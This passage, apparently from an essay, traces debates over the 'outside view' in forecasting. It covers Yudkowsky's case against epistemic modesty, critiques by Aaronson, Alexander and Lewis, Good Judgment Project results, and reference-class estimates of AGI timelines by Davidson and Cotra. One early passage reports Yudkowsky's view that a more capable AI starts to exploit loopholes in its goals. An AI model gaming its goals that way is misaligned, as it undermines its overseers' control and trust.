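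He then shows that the rule leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments in which people think they are awake are dreams, then by Rule M everyone reading at their desk should believe there is a one-in-three chance that they are dreaming. A machine that was more intelligent than any human would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone who had claimed such intelligence before was human and mistaken.

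The argument works against Rule M, but few people hold anything so strict. Finney, for example, allowed exceptions for good reasons, which Rule M forbids. Yudkowsky replies that allowing exceptions brings back the question of when to trust your own judgment over the majority's. He had asked one advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that anyone who allows himself that answer is already trusting his own judgment about when to disagree with the majority.

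There is a mathematical argument for modesty too. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't both know that they disagree and go on disagreeing. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the result to less ideal conditions. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but not the advice people draw from it. Aumann's reasoners agree because each uses all the evidence, including the other's opinion, and neither ever abandons their own best estimate for the sake of agreement.

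Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months writing a script to teach local LessWrong groups to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent. His colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find a few volunteers and improvise a lesson instead. The script failed badly. He concluded that she was at least as good as he was at judging which of two people was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He adds that any outsider going by reputation at the time would have told Salamon to defer to him.

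### Three conversations

In the chapter "Blind Empiricism", Yudkowsky describes three conversations with people who he thought had become too distrustful of theories. He changed or removed the details and asks readers to treat his account as "an unfair and biased illustration" of the ideas.

In one conversation about AI experiments, Yudkowsky said that when people wrote code to test an idea he cared about, he wanted to see the code before he heard the result, so that he could predict it. He wanted practice at predicting because an experiment with an AI much smarter than people might leave no second chance. He also feared that someone would present a result he had expected as evidence against him. For instance, he believes that making a weak AI system smarter will often make it more helpful, and that it starts to exploit loopholes in its goals only at a higher level of ability. People had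 shortened this to the claim that smarter systems are always less obedient, which an experiment on a weak system would seem to refute.

A technically trained supporter of Yudkowsky's institute objected to the request for a prediction. Yudkowsky suspects the supporter heard "make a prediction" as "make a prediction instead of doing the experiment". His point was that an experiment tests a theory only if somebody has said beforehand what the theory implies.

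The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agrees only in part. He thinks a theory's supporters should get to say what they expect, but should not have the final word on what it predicts, since they could then twist it to fit anything. He wants other people to be able to work out the prediction themselves. The two requests are compatible, and together they would have improved the 2010 dispute, in which hardly anyone had written down what any theory of AI implied.

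In another conversation, the founder of a company building a web application wanted to put a primitive version in front of users as early as possible. Yudkowsky predicted that they wouldn't want it, because it was not yet the best tool for any task they had. One group had already turned down an early version, which disheartened the founder. Yudkowsky thought the founder could learn nothing from the refusal because he had never worked out what those users were trying to do.

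Aaronson sides with the founder because early users can reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about. They may never reach the clever features, for example, because they can't work out how to create an account. Yudkowsky's own experience with the sunk-cost script also supports Aaronson. One chapter later, he concluded from it that he should never craft something carefully when he could improvise a version and test it at once, even if he expected that version to fail. The founder had been following almost exactly this rule.

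Only the remaining conversation involves the outside view directly. In it, Yudkowsky talks to a founder who made a physical product, which Yudkowsky calls "Snowshoes" to disguise it. Asked why he wasn't aiming for enormous growth, the founder replied that most companies in a related industry, "Flippers", were not very large, so he shouldn't expect his to be larger than their average. Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products for quite different purposes. He asked how many existing snowshoes people would benefit from replacing, and the founder said this sounded like fantasy.

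In the Flippers industry, an assembled Deluxe version sold for much more than a Basic one, though assembly was easy, and the founder assumed his snowshoes would have the same price gap. Yudkowsky suggested that flipper buyers who cared about price all bought Basic, so only those who didn't care bought Deluxe. Snowshoe customers were different people with few alternatives, and they might pay about the same for either version. The founder answered that such an explanation would be easy to make up.

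It would, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that his was right. But the founder was also using the outside view poorly. Company sizes are so uneven that an average describes few companies, and Kahneman and Tversky would have had him look at the whole distribution. Knowing how large similar companies became might help an investor decide how much to risk, but it doesn't tell the founder whom to sell to or what to build next. To decide that, he needs some account of why people would buy his product.

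The three stories illustrate Yudkowsky's worry more than they support it, since he reports no sales figures or later results. Aaronson complains that without the details, the advice would be good for some possible companies and terrible for others.

Yudkowsky admits that avoiding theories may protect people who can't drop a theory when the evidence goes against it. He would still rather watch twenty aspiring rationalists "fail painfully" until one learns the skill than have nobody learn it. A community might reasonably accept that outcome, but it is worse for the nineteen who fail.

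### Where Yudkowsky keeps the outside view

Yudkowsky's rule is close to the one he had argued for since 2008, that the outside view works best among causally similar cases and fails where the causes differ. He still recommends the method for planning Christmas shopping. In other cases, he writes that it often "can't compete with a good theory", and he again cites the first Moon rocket.

In *Book review* (2017), on his blog Bayesian Investor, the investor Peter McCluskey says Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard" in his case against the outside view. He agrees that some people wrongly use the outside view to dismiss theory, and says he has occasionally done so himself. But Tetlock, who had studied the forecasters with the best records, advises people to look for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and then to balance the outside view with the inside view. McCluskey trusts Tetlock on this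 more than he trusts Yudkowsky, who he thinks treats the two views as rivals. He also takes Yudkowsky's complaints about reference class tennis as a sign that Yudkowsky overestimates how well he understands his opponents.

Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula combines the inside and outside views, with r measuring how far to trust the forecaster's own guess. For engineers calculating a rocket's path, r is close to 1, so they can almost ignore the record of earlier rockets, while a student planning an essay should stay near the average. Yudkowsky's remark about good theories is then true by definition, and the hard part is knowing whether a theory is good before anyone has tested it.

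McCluskey also notices that the book begins with a base rate for how often respected institutions have harmful incentives. Yudkowsky needs this base rate to make his distrust of the Bank of Japan plausible. In practice he combines the inside and outside views, even where he writes as if a reader had to choose between them.

### Hero Licensing

Yudkowsky discusses the outside view as a limit on ambition most fully in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue that supplements *Inadequate Equilibria*. It is set in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction meant to show readers what clear thinking is like from the inside. By 2014 it had become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site. In the dialogue, a masked visitor from 2014 describes this success to the younger Yudkowsky and asks how likely it seems. He says about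 10%. Pat Modesto, a critic who knows the fan fiction world well, says 0.1% and considers even that generous.

Pat's estimate is a careful outside view. Of 500,000 stories, nine in ten are bad, and nine in ten of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat grants that Yudkowsky could reach the best tenth of those, which would give him one chance in 500 of coming first. Pat lowers this to one in 1,000 because other sites have stronger writers.

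Yudkowsky answers that he has read the best of the competing stories. The number of rivals is useful to someone who knows nothing else about them, but it adds little for someone who has read their work and can see how hard it would be to beat. He also says that he is "already walking outside" any reference class Pat might choose, meaning that he draws no conclusion about himself from the class, in either direction, and will find out by trying.

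Pat next asks Yudkowsky for the conditions of success and gives each a probability of 80% for keeping up his enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for producing the story he imagines and 50% for learning as he goes. The product is 5%, half of Yudkowsky's estimate, and it doesn't yet account for how readers respond. Yudkowsky calls this a trick. The conditions are not independent, since an enthusiastic writer also writes faster. Some are also unnecessary, because a story can find its audience before the author slows down. And people tend to give a middling probability to anything they are asked about, so a longer list always produces a lower answer, with ten conditions at 70% each coming to less than 3%.

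In 2006 he had used similar arithmetic against Kurzweil, whose predictions he found too detailed to be true. The two positions are consistent, because a forecast is true only if all its details are, whereas a project can survive the failure of some of its parts.

Yudkowsky attributes Pat's doubts to concern about social status. Pat asks what he has already written that would justify such hopes, which Yudkowsky calls asking to see his "hero license". Pat would give an established fan fiction author one chance in ten of succeeding, and the novelist Neil Gaiman two in three. Another character, Maude, has no particular respect for fan fiction. She finds it absurd that Yudkowsky might contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match those of the people who run it, while Pat thinks this fairly likely because hardly anyone else is trying. Yudkowsky concludes that each critic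 is making up probabilities to protect the status hierarchy they care about.

That may describe some critics, but the example does not show it. Gaiman is famous largely because he writes well, so an estimate that rises with his fame may reflect his skill. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same point in his *Book Review*. If John has never taken a mathematics class and claims to have solved a famous problem in computer science, people who doubt him are using a rule of thumb that is right most of the time, and need not be guarding anyone's status.

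The dialogue is poor evidence about forecasting, because the conversation never took place and Yudkowsky wrote most of it in 2014, when he knew that the story had succeeded. If he had recorded his 10% estimate in 2010, the success would have favoured it over Pat's by a hundred to one. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether he forecast well or was lucky. If a thousand ambitious people each had Pat's one chance in a thousand, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeded, and only the winners would have a reason to write such a dialogue. To show that his 10% estimates are accurate, Yudkowsky would need a list of his other ambitious projects, with about nine failures for every success.

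He does claim to have practised. He had taken a ten-question test, giving a range he was 90% sure contained each answer, and exactly one answer fell outside its range. He also cites research by Keith Stanovich and Richard West that found 88% of subjects systematically overconfident. He needs only to match the other 12%, which he doesn't think is very hard.

The test gives him some support. Suppose that 12% of people are right nine times in ten when they say they are 90% sure, and that everyone else is right seven times in ten. On ten questions, a person in the accurate group would miss exactly one 39% of the time, and anyone else would do so 12% of the time. A person who misses exactly one therefore has about a 30% chance of belonging to the accurate group, up from 12%. Settling the matter would take many more questions, and accuracy on test questions does not guarantee accuracy about a novel.

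### What a bad reasoner would think

Alexander liked most of the book, but he called the part about the outside view "basically a hit job". His best example is his father, who used to attend time-share sales presentations and come home each time convinced that he should buy one. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and that the sellers were good at seeming honest. He still found the presentation convincing, but he accepted that he was a typical attendee and didn't buy.

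Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform others and accomplish great things. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, because modesty is meant to prevent disasters, and people don't become famous for avoiding mistakes such as buying a time-share.

He doesn't accept every form of modesty. About half of Americans believe in creation, but he doesn't think a biologist should therefore be only 50% sure of evolution. He has also met many people who agree that partisan news distorts everyone's politics but say their own source is an exception because it cites real statistics. He wanted the book to offer a way to tell the biologist from the partisan, but found only vague tips.

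Yudkowsky advises readers to spend most of their time on the question itself, less on how reliable they and the experts are, and very little on whether someone else would judge that reliability better. A poor reasoner can follow this advice and become more confident. Yudkowsky replies with a saying among programmers that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. He thinks looking for advice that a crank couldn't misuse is equally futile, and he expects his readers to reason better than average.

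Alexander accepts that this is probably true of the readers, but he compares the advice to an investment guide that tells people to buy lots of stocks and comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. A commenter on Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's motives except his own. Aaronson answered that many people think they are the one unbiased observer, and that some of them are right on some subjects, which is enough to make them worth reading.

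The calculation about the ten-question test suggests a better answer than either side gave. A fact about oneself is useful evidence only if it is more often true of good reasoners than of bad ones. Feeling sure doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does having an explanation for why one's own case is different, since Alexander's father had both. A record of predictions that someone else could check does meet it. So does a difference in incentives, because a time-share salesman gains by deceiving the buyer, while an economist who criticises the Bank of Japan gains little if the policy changes. Yudkowsky uses this kind of evidence in his better examples, but he doesn't require it of his readers.

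### Lewis's defence of modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, published the strongest case for the other side, *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), on 29 October 2017, one day after Yudkowsky's first chapter. He argued that people should pay almost no attention to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should instead adopt something close to an idealised consensus of the relevant experts in virtually all cases. He recommended this particularly to rationalists and effective altruists. One of his examples is day trading, in which amateurs trade shares against professionals on their own hunches.

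This is more demanding than Finney's default and more plausible, because it relies on people who have studied the question instead of on everyone. It avoids Yudkowsky's problem about God only if someone can say who the experts are. A believer would nominate priests, and an atheist might nominate scientists. To choose between them, a person has to consider the question itself at least a little, and so still relies on private judgment. A later reader of the essay objected that if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty, a modest person has to reject it too.

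One of Yudkowsky's own arguments has a similar weakness. He suggests that modest people contradict themselves because they are very sure of modesty, which is itself a controversial theory. A LessWrong commenter replied that they can consistently believe that modesty suits people like them on most questions and that this belief is an exception. The commenter thought the particular cases in the early chapters showed where modesty goes wrong much better than the general argument against it did.

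Lewis's readers also discussed a distinction that removes much of the conflict. An impression is what someone concludes from the arguments alone, while a belief also takes into account that others disagree. One reader traced the consensus on these words to the comments under a 2008 post by Finney. With this distinction, the maker of Snowshoes could develop a detailed theory of his customers and tell people about it, while borrowing money as if his chances were ordinary. Sharing impressions also protects the group, because if everyone reports only the consensus, nobody adds new information to it and a common error will never come to light.

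The distinction doesn't settle how far a belief should move away from an impression, and track records would help with that. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter one of the forecasting tournaments that the US government was funding, since combined forecasts had beaten nearly every individual in them. Others replied that the tournaments had also found people who did consistently better than the rest, which counts against the idea that nobody can know they are unusually good. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky says he hadn't joined Tetlock's study, though he bets when he gets the chance.

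### What readers took from the book

Some readers say the book changed their habits. One wrote under *Hero Licensing* that they had never asked themselves how likely their creative ideas were to succeed, because they had not felt allowed to. Once they did, they thought they had been foolish to neglect those ideas. Another said the book changed how they evaluated projects much more than the dialogue did. These are first reactions from people who chose to comment, and nobody reported later whether the projects worked.

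McCluskey was not convinced that modesty is generally harmful, and he expected the book to please Yudkowsky's existing fans without gaining him many new ones. The LessWrong post *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees with the main argument but finds it fairly obvious, and its author had never encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. The book inspired Thinking Complete's *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a post about disagreement whose author then discovered that Lewis had just published very similar points. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson called himself a contrarian in many ways and Yudkowsky an even greater one.

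LessWrong had no official position. Lewis posted his defence of modesty there under the name Thrasymachus, and a moderator promoted it after long hesitation. Another reader had encouraged the promotion because the post would appear alongside Yudkowsky's book, but worried that people would take Lewis's strong version of modesty for everything Yudkowsky meant by the term.

The longest record of the book's influence is the list of pages that link to *Hero Licensing*, which contains more than eighty posts and comments, some of them duplicates, from November 2017 to April 2026. One is a December 2022 comment on the curated LessWrong essay *Be less scared of overconfidence*, whose title could serve as a summary of Yudkowsky's advice. The links don't show agreement or how many users changed their minds, but the titles suggest what people wanted the dialogue for. Several concern impostor syndrome,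 raising other people's aspirations or finding one's own path, and comparatively few concern forecasting. The exceptions include two posts from December 2021, in which Yudkowsky argued about when AI would arrive.

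## Two proposals to retire the phrase "outside view", 2013 and 2021

By 2013, the argument over AI had stalled over which past cases to use. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a way around this in a LessWrong post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*. He accepted Yudkowsky's account of when the inside and outside views each work, but said that some questions suit neither because their causes are both unusual and poorly understood. He thought people still disagreed about how to approach those questions.

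His example of a successful inside view was a prediction about processor speed. Speed had risen steadily for decades, through several changes of technology, so anyone going by the record would have expected it to keep rising. People who reasoned from physics saw that chips were not becoming energy-efficient fast enough and would overheat. They expected the trend to break around 2005, and it broke in 2004.

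Commenters asked whether anyone had said so beforehand, and Muehlhauser had a researcher read the chip industry's published roadmaps. The researcher found that engineers had identified the physical problems well in advance and dated them accurately, but found nobody who had predicted that the trend would break, only warnings that it might. The roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still projected far faster chips than anyone went on to build, though their publishers called these figures targets. The example is therefore less clear-cut than Muehlhauser made it seem, because the engineers knew the causes but also knew that colleagues had found a way past earlier obstacles.

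### Several outside views at once

Muehlhauser's remedy for reference class tennis was to consult several classes instead of choosing one, give more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjust the forecast for anything important that none of them covers.

Muehlhauser illustrated this with a visitor to San Francisco choosing a restaurant. The visitor has three outside views: online reviews, a friend's opinion, and how much the visitor usually enjoys Asian food. He gave no figures, but suppose these suggest 7, 9 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the forecast is 3.5 + 2.7 + 1.6 = 7.8. Then someone gives the visitor a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. No record of past dinners covers this, so the visitor reasons from how the fruit works and lowers the forecast to, say, 4.

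The weights hardly matter here, because any choice gives an answer between 7 and 9, but they matter when the classes disagree. If one class of past cases puts the chance of an AI transformation near 0% and another puts it at 60%, the combined forecast can land anywhere between them, and the two sides can argue about weights instead of classes. The visitor can also learn the weights by eating out often and noticing whose advice was good, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of unprecedented events.

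*Combining forecasts*, a later post on the same technique, shows how a forecaster might set weights with little data. Its example is whether a book will stay among the top three bestsellers. The largest class, books that were in the top three a week earlier, resembles the book least. A much closer class, which also matches the book's recent climb, contains only two books, one of which stayed. The post suggests scoring each class out of ten for its size and its resemblance to the case, then using those scores to weight the average. The scores are guesses, but others can inspect them and check the forecast against the next week's list.

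Muehlhauser also asked people to stop saying "the outside view" and to say "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead. He thought "the" made people too confident in one reference class and ended conversations, whereas the plural encouraged them to discuss how much weight each class deserved. He cited a study of gender-neutral language as evidence that small changes in wording affect thought. Years later, a commenter warned that the study had probably not survived psychology's replication crisis, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, because saying "an outside view" already implies that there are others.

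One reader asked whether choosing and weighting many outside views was itself an inside view. Another replied that the danger was in having a free choice, and that a forecaster could fix the method before looking at the question, for instance by deciding which ten experts to ask. Fixing the method first would also have addressed Yudkowsky's complaint about Hanson's choice of reference class in their 2005 exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list.

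### What the Good Judgment Project tested

The next proposal came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had begun as an advocate of the outside view and later led the team that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. While working for AI Impacts, he reviewed the best available evidence on forecasting. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015.

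Five university teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics and mostly due to be settled within a year. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credited the win to training, to teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, to grouping the best forecasters together, and to the formulas that combined everyone's answers.

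The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on average.

The project also tested training by randomly giving some volunteers a course that took less than an hour and others none. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported the results for people who forecast alone.

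| Year | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are solid gains for an hour's reading, and the courses probably caused them, since people were assigned at random. They are weaker evidence that the outside view in particular helps. The probability course taught comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, but it also taught averaging, statistical models and common biases. The scenario course taught people to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases, which is close to an inside view. In the only year that compared the two courses, they worked equally well.

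The direct evidence about reference classes comes from the fourth year, when trained volunteers could tick which principles they had used to explain a forecast. The 580 explanations that mentioned comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better. The next best principles averaged 0.26, trained forecasters who ticked nothing averaged 0.37, and explanations from the untrained group averaged 0.49. When all ten principles were analyzed together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better forecasts.

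But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and Kokotajlo suspected that they did so on questions that were easier because a good class existed. The other ticks support his suspicion. "Post-mortem analysis" had the worst average, 1.04, which Chang and colleagues attributed to people writing post-mortems after bad forecasts. "Other perspectives should inform forecasts" averaged 0.63, although Tetlock recommends consulting other perspectives.

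Tetlock's advice is to start from the outside view and then adjust it with the inside view. *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, uses the example of guessing whether a particular family owns a pet. A good forecaster first looks up the share of American households that have one, which was 62%, and only then considers this family's house and children. For harder questions, the forecaster also splits the problem into parts, looks for other people's views, repeats the process and combines the results. Kokotajlo noted that the project's best forecasters often used several reference classes for one question, much as Muehlhauser had advised.

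In 2019 Kokotajlo concluded that people who forecast AI should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". He knew this was an extrapolation. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance for forecasts five years ahead, and the AI questions that interested him reached much further. In the shorter summary that AI Impacts published under the same title (2019), he listed fifteen things associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. A good record in the same field came first, and the outside view came twelfth.

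### One name for many methods

Two years later, Kokotajlo thought the concept was doing more harm than good. Rationalists use "taboo a word" to mean stop using it and say what you mean instead. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he asked people to do this permanently with "outside view" and "inside view". Someone had told him that people had to rely on outside views to understand AI takeoff because nobody had ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

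From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by the term. The table compares the main items with the tournament evidence.

| What people called an outside view | Typical use | What the tournaments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counting how often similar events happened | The training taught it, and it went with the best scores |
| Extending a trend | Projecting world output to date the arrival of AI | The training taught it with cautions, and simple extrapolations beat the experts in Tetlock's earlier study |
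| Mixing several methods | Averaging models with weights chosen by feel | Combining many people's forecasts worked well, by formula |
| Deferring to a large group | Adopting the result of an expert survey | Crowds did well on political questions a few months ahead |
| Correcting for a bias | Adding years to a date because one's friends are excitable | The training warned about biases, but nobody tested guessed corrections |
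| Distrusting the weird | Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction | No test |
| Stating a prior | Calling an event unlikely from intuition | No test |

Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI would arrive, based on estimates of the computing power AI would need, was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He counted deferring to many people as an outside view and deferring to a few trusted people as an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

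This confusion mattered to him because people knew that Kahneman and Tetlock had shown the value of the outside view, and they gave the same credit to anything else called by that name. Someone who said "on the outside view, this is unlikely" could seem to be following the science while relying on a feeling that the idea was strange. Correcting for bias was a subtler case. Kahneman's planners could correct their optimism because records showed how large it was. Someone who adds a few years to a forecast because their community is biased toward early dates is guessing the size of the correction, and usually hasn't considered biases in the other direction.

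Kokotajlo's list of replacements included "analogy", "deference", "intuition" and "reference class forecasting". He still liked most of the methods the phrase covered and said he loved reference classes. His proposal was therefore narrower than Yudkowsky's case in *Inadequate Equilibria*, though he recommended the book.

He also objected to a recipe that he thought had become common and had partly adopted himself. In this recipe, the forecaster makes some outside-view estimates, makes inside-view estimates too if they feel expert enough, and takes a weighted sum of the two, choosing the weights by intuition. People took this to be Tetlock's method. Tetlock does tell forecasters to merge the two views, but by "outside view" he means a base rate, and he also tells them to split the question into parts and seek other opinions.

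When the categories are loose, the same evidence can produce different forecasts. In an invented example, a forecaster has four estimates of the chance of an event: 9% from a reference class, 30% from an expert survey, 1% from a sense that the idea is weird, and 60% from a causal model. If the first three are outside views, they average 13%, and weighting the two sides equally produces a forecast of about 37%. If the forecaster instead thinks of the surveyed experts as a trusted few, the survey becomes an inside view. The outside average is then 5% and the inside average 45%, for a forecast of 25%. In both cases, the sense of weirdness counts as much as the reference class because both are labeled outside views.

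In the comments, Kokotajlo said this recipe was probably better than intuition alone, since it makes people consider more arguments. He thought Tetlock's full method was better still, and knew of no evidence that dividing estimates into inside and outside helped more than dividing them in some other way.

### Davidson's reference classes

When Kokotajlo asked people what they meant by "outside view", a few could point to real reference classes and data. His example was Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost.

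In the simplest version, each year of AI research counts as one trial that might have produced AGI. Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures as 1/(n + 2). If the trials began with the Dartmouth project in 1956, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success was 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson found severe problems with this calculation. One is easy to see, because before any trial the formula gives 1/2, so a person using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with even odds. Open Philanthropy's version of the report describes how he replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that includes it as a special case. A simple member of that family is

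chance in the next year = 1/(N + n)

where 1/N is the chance in the very first year. The chance of success at some point in the next m years is then m/(N + n + m − 1). The formula can't supply N, and this is where reference classes come in. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* gives ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures as two examples. A class whose members usually succeed quickly implies a small N, and one whose members usually take centuries implies a large N.

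The next table uses invented success rates to show how much this choice matters. It assumes yearly trials from 1956 and no AGI by 2020.

| Share of the class achieved within 100 years | Implied chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 101 | 8.9% |
| 25% | 1 in 301 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1 in 901 | 1.6% |

Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, though other plausible inputs give 1% to 18%. For 2100, its central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

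The forecast also depends on the definition of a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that one of Davidson's three definitions counts a trial each time the total amount of research ever done grows by 1%. If that total grows by 10% a year, each year contains about ten trials, so a boom in research raises the estimated chance of AGI arriving soon.

This is still reference class forecasting, but it is better than taw's because a critic can see each input and replace it. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* observed that the model's results depend mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. Another thought it made no sense to speak of a first trial and called the idea useless. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, pointed out that the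 same prior should apply to mind reading, accurate ten-year forecasts and a cure for ageing. This is a helpful check, because someone who finds 8% by 2036 far too high for mind reading has a reason to doubt either the class or their own confidence.

Davidson wrote that he also sometimes limited the inputs based on what final probability he thought was reasonable. That is sensible for someone trying to make their beliefs consistent, but it makes the result less independent of what he already thought.

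The estimate from a model like this changes only when another year passes without AGI. With a first-year chance of 1 in 301, the yearly chance in 2021 was 1 in 365. If 2026 ends without AGI, it will fall to 1 in 371, even though AI has improved enormously since 2021. Davidson offered his figure as a prior, to be adjusted for what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo praised the estimate for being explicit but didn't adopt it as his own forecast.

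### Objections in the comments

Yudkowsky worried that the change of vocabulary would achieve nothing. He predicted that people would say "reference class forecasting" instead, while still picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted and claiming Tetlock's authority for it. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is making an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view. He said the successful experiments involved drawing again from "the same bag". Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his list but still expected the new wording to help, because anyone who hears "reference class" will naturally ask which class and why that one.

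The rule works well for Christmas shopping, but Hanson's growth modes (animal brains, hunters, farmers and factories) differ from each other so much that an AI economy may pass the test. A forecaster therefore also needs to require that a class of very different cases give only a very wide forecast.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had described a difference of degree, because even predicting this year's shopping from the last ten years requires judging that this year is like them, though that judgment is much easier than one about AI. The commenter also doubted that reference classes were more open to wishful thinking than other methods.

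The longest objection came from a commenter who had rarely found the term confusing, since people usually said which trend or survey they meant. This commenter wanted to keep "outside view" for reasoning from statistics or similar cases without a causal model, and thought most intellectuals did too little of it. The forecasting tournaments also offered some reassurance about reference class tennis. Every political question has many possible reference classes, yet good forecasters chose well enough to beat other forecasters. This is the best point against the sceptics, because it shows that people can learn to choose a class when results arrive every few months, though nobody can learn that way about an event that happens once.

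The commenter's example was the claim that AI had reached the level of insects. In the late 2010s, some people argued that computers had recently matched an insect's brain in power and AI had recently matched its behaviour, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the human brain. But around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already called the machines of his day insect-like, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that AI reached roughly that level in the 1970s. The commenter thought these earlier claims should have made people more suspicious of the new one.

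A further reply questioned the record, arguing that Bostrom's remark looked like a quip and that his larger point, that early AI had failed for lack of computing power, had held up well. The commenter conceded that the old cases would count for less as people compared AI with insects more carefully. To decide whether the earlier writers' claims belonged in the reference class, the commenters had to examine what those writers meant, which takes the kind of detailed judgment that an outside view is supposed to set aside.

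This commenter preferred to drop "the" and speak of "an outside view", as a reader of the commenter's earlier post, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, had suggested. Muehlhauser had proposed the same change eight years before, and a March 2021 comment under that post linked to his article, so his proposal probably reached the discussion that way. Kokotajlo thought the word "the" wasn't the main problem, because "an outside view" could still mean a gut feeling.

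### Usage after the proposals

Muehlhauser's advice spread slowly. *Model Combination and Adjustment* lists 29 posts and comments that link to it. Twelve date from 2013 and 2014, and ten from 2020, when *Multitudinous outside views* revived the argument. That post objected that people who can't find a good reference class use a poor one, and treat having one as an argument in itself. One reader approved of the name "the the fallacy" for assuming that there is only one reference class. Three of the links date from after 2021, and two of those are in translations of a 2016 article.

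Kokotajlo at least changed his own advice. He still endorsed his 2019 review of the evidence, but when he looked back at it, he quoted his newer post to show where he now disagreed.

People still use the phrase "outside view" despite both proposals. LessWrong writers were still linking to both *Planning Fallacy* and *Hero Licensing* in 2026, but these links are better evidence that people kept reading the old arguments than of what anyone now means by the term. Someone could check whether Kokotajlo's 20% has risen by sampling posts from before and after 2021 that mention an outside view and comparing the share that name a reference class.

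## Yudkowsky against brain comparisons and trend lines as forecasts of AI, 2021

Kokotajlo had listed Ajeya Cotra's AI forecast as both an inside view and an outside view, and it does have parts of each. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when to expect transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. With no past case to go by, she estimated how much computation such a system would take by comparing it with brains, then extended existing trends to find when somebody could afford it. The comparison is an analogy, while the trends are an outside view whose past cases are earlier points on the same line.

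In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked LessWrong readers not to share the report's graphs widely, because it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's position. The report became influential anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, said its method was the biggest input into his own AI timelines, apart from his trust in other people.

### From a brain to a date

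Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scott Alexander explained her central figures in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. The brain has about 10^15 connections between neurons. If each passes on a signal once a second, and each signal counts as one FLOP, the brain does 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra assumed engineers would do ten times worse than nature, which raised the figure to 10^16. She estimated that a neural network doing that much computation would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10^11.

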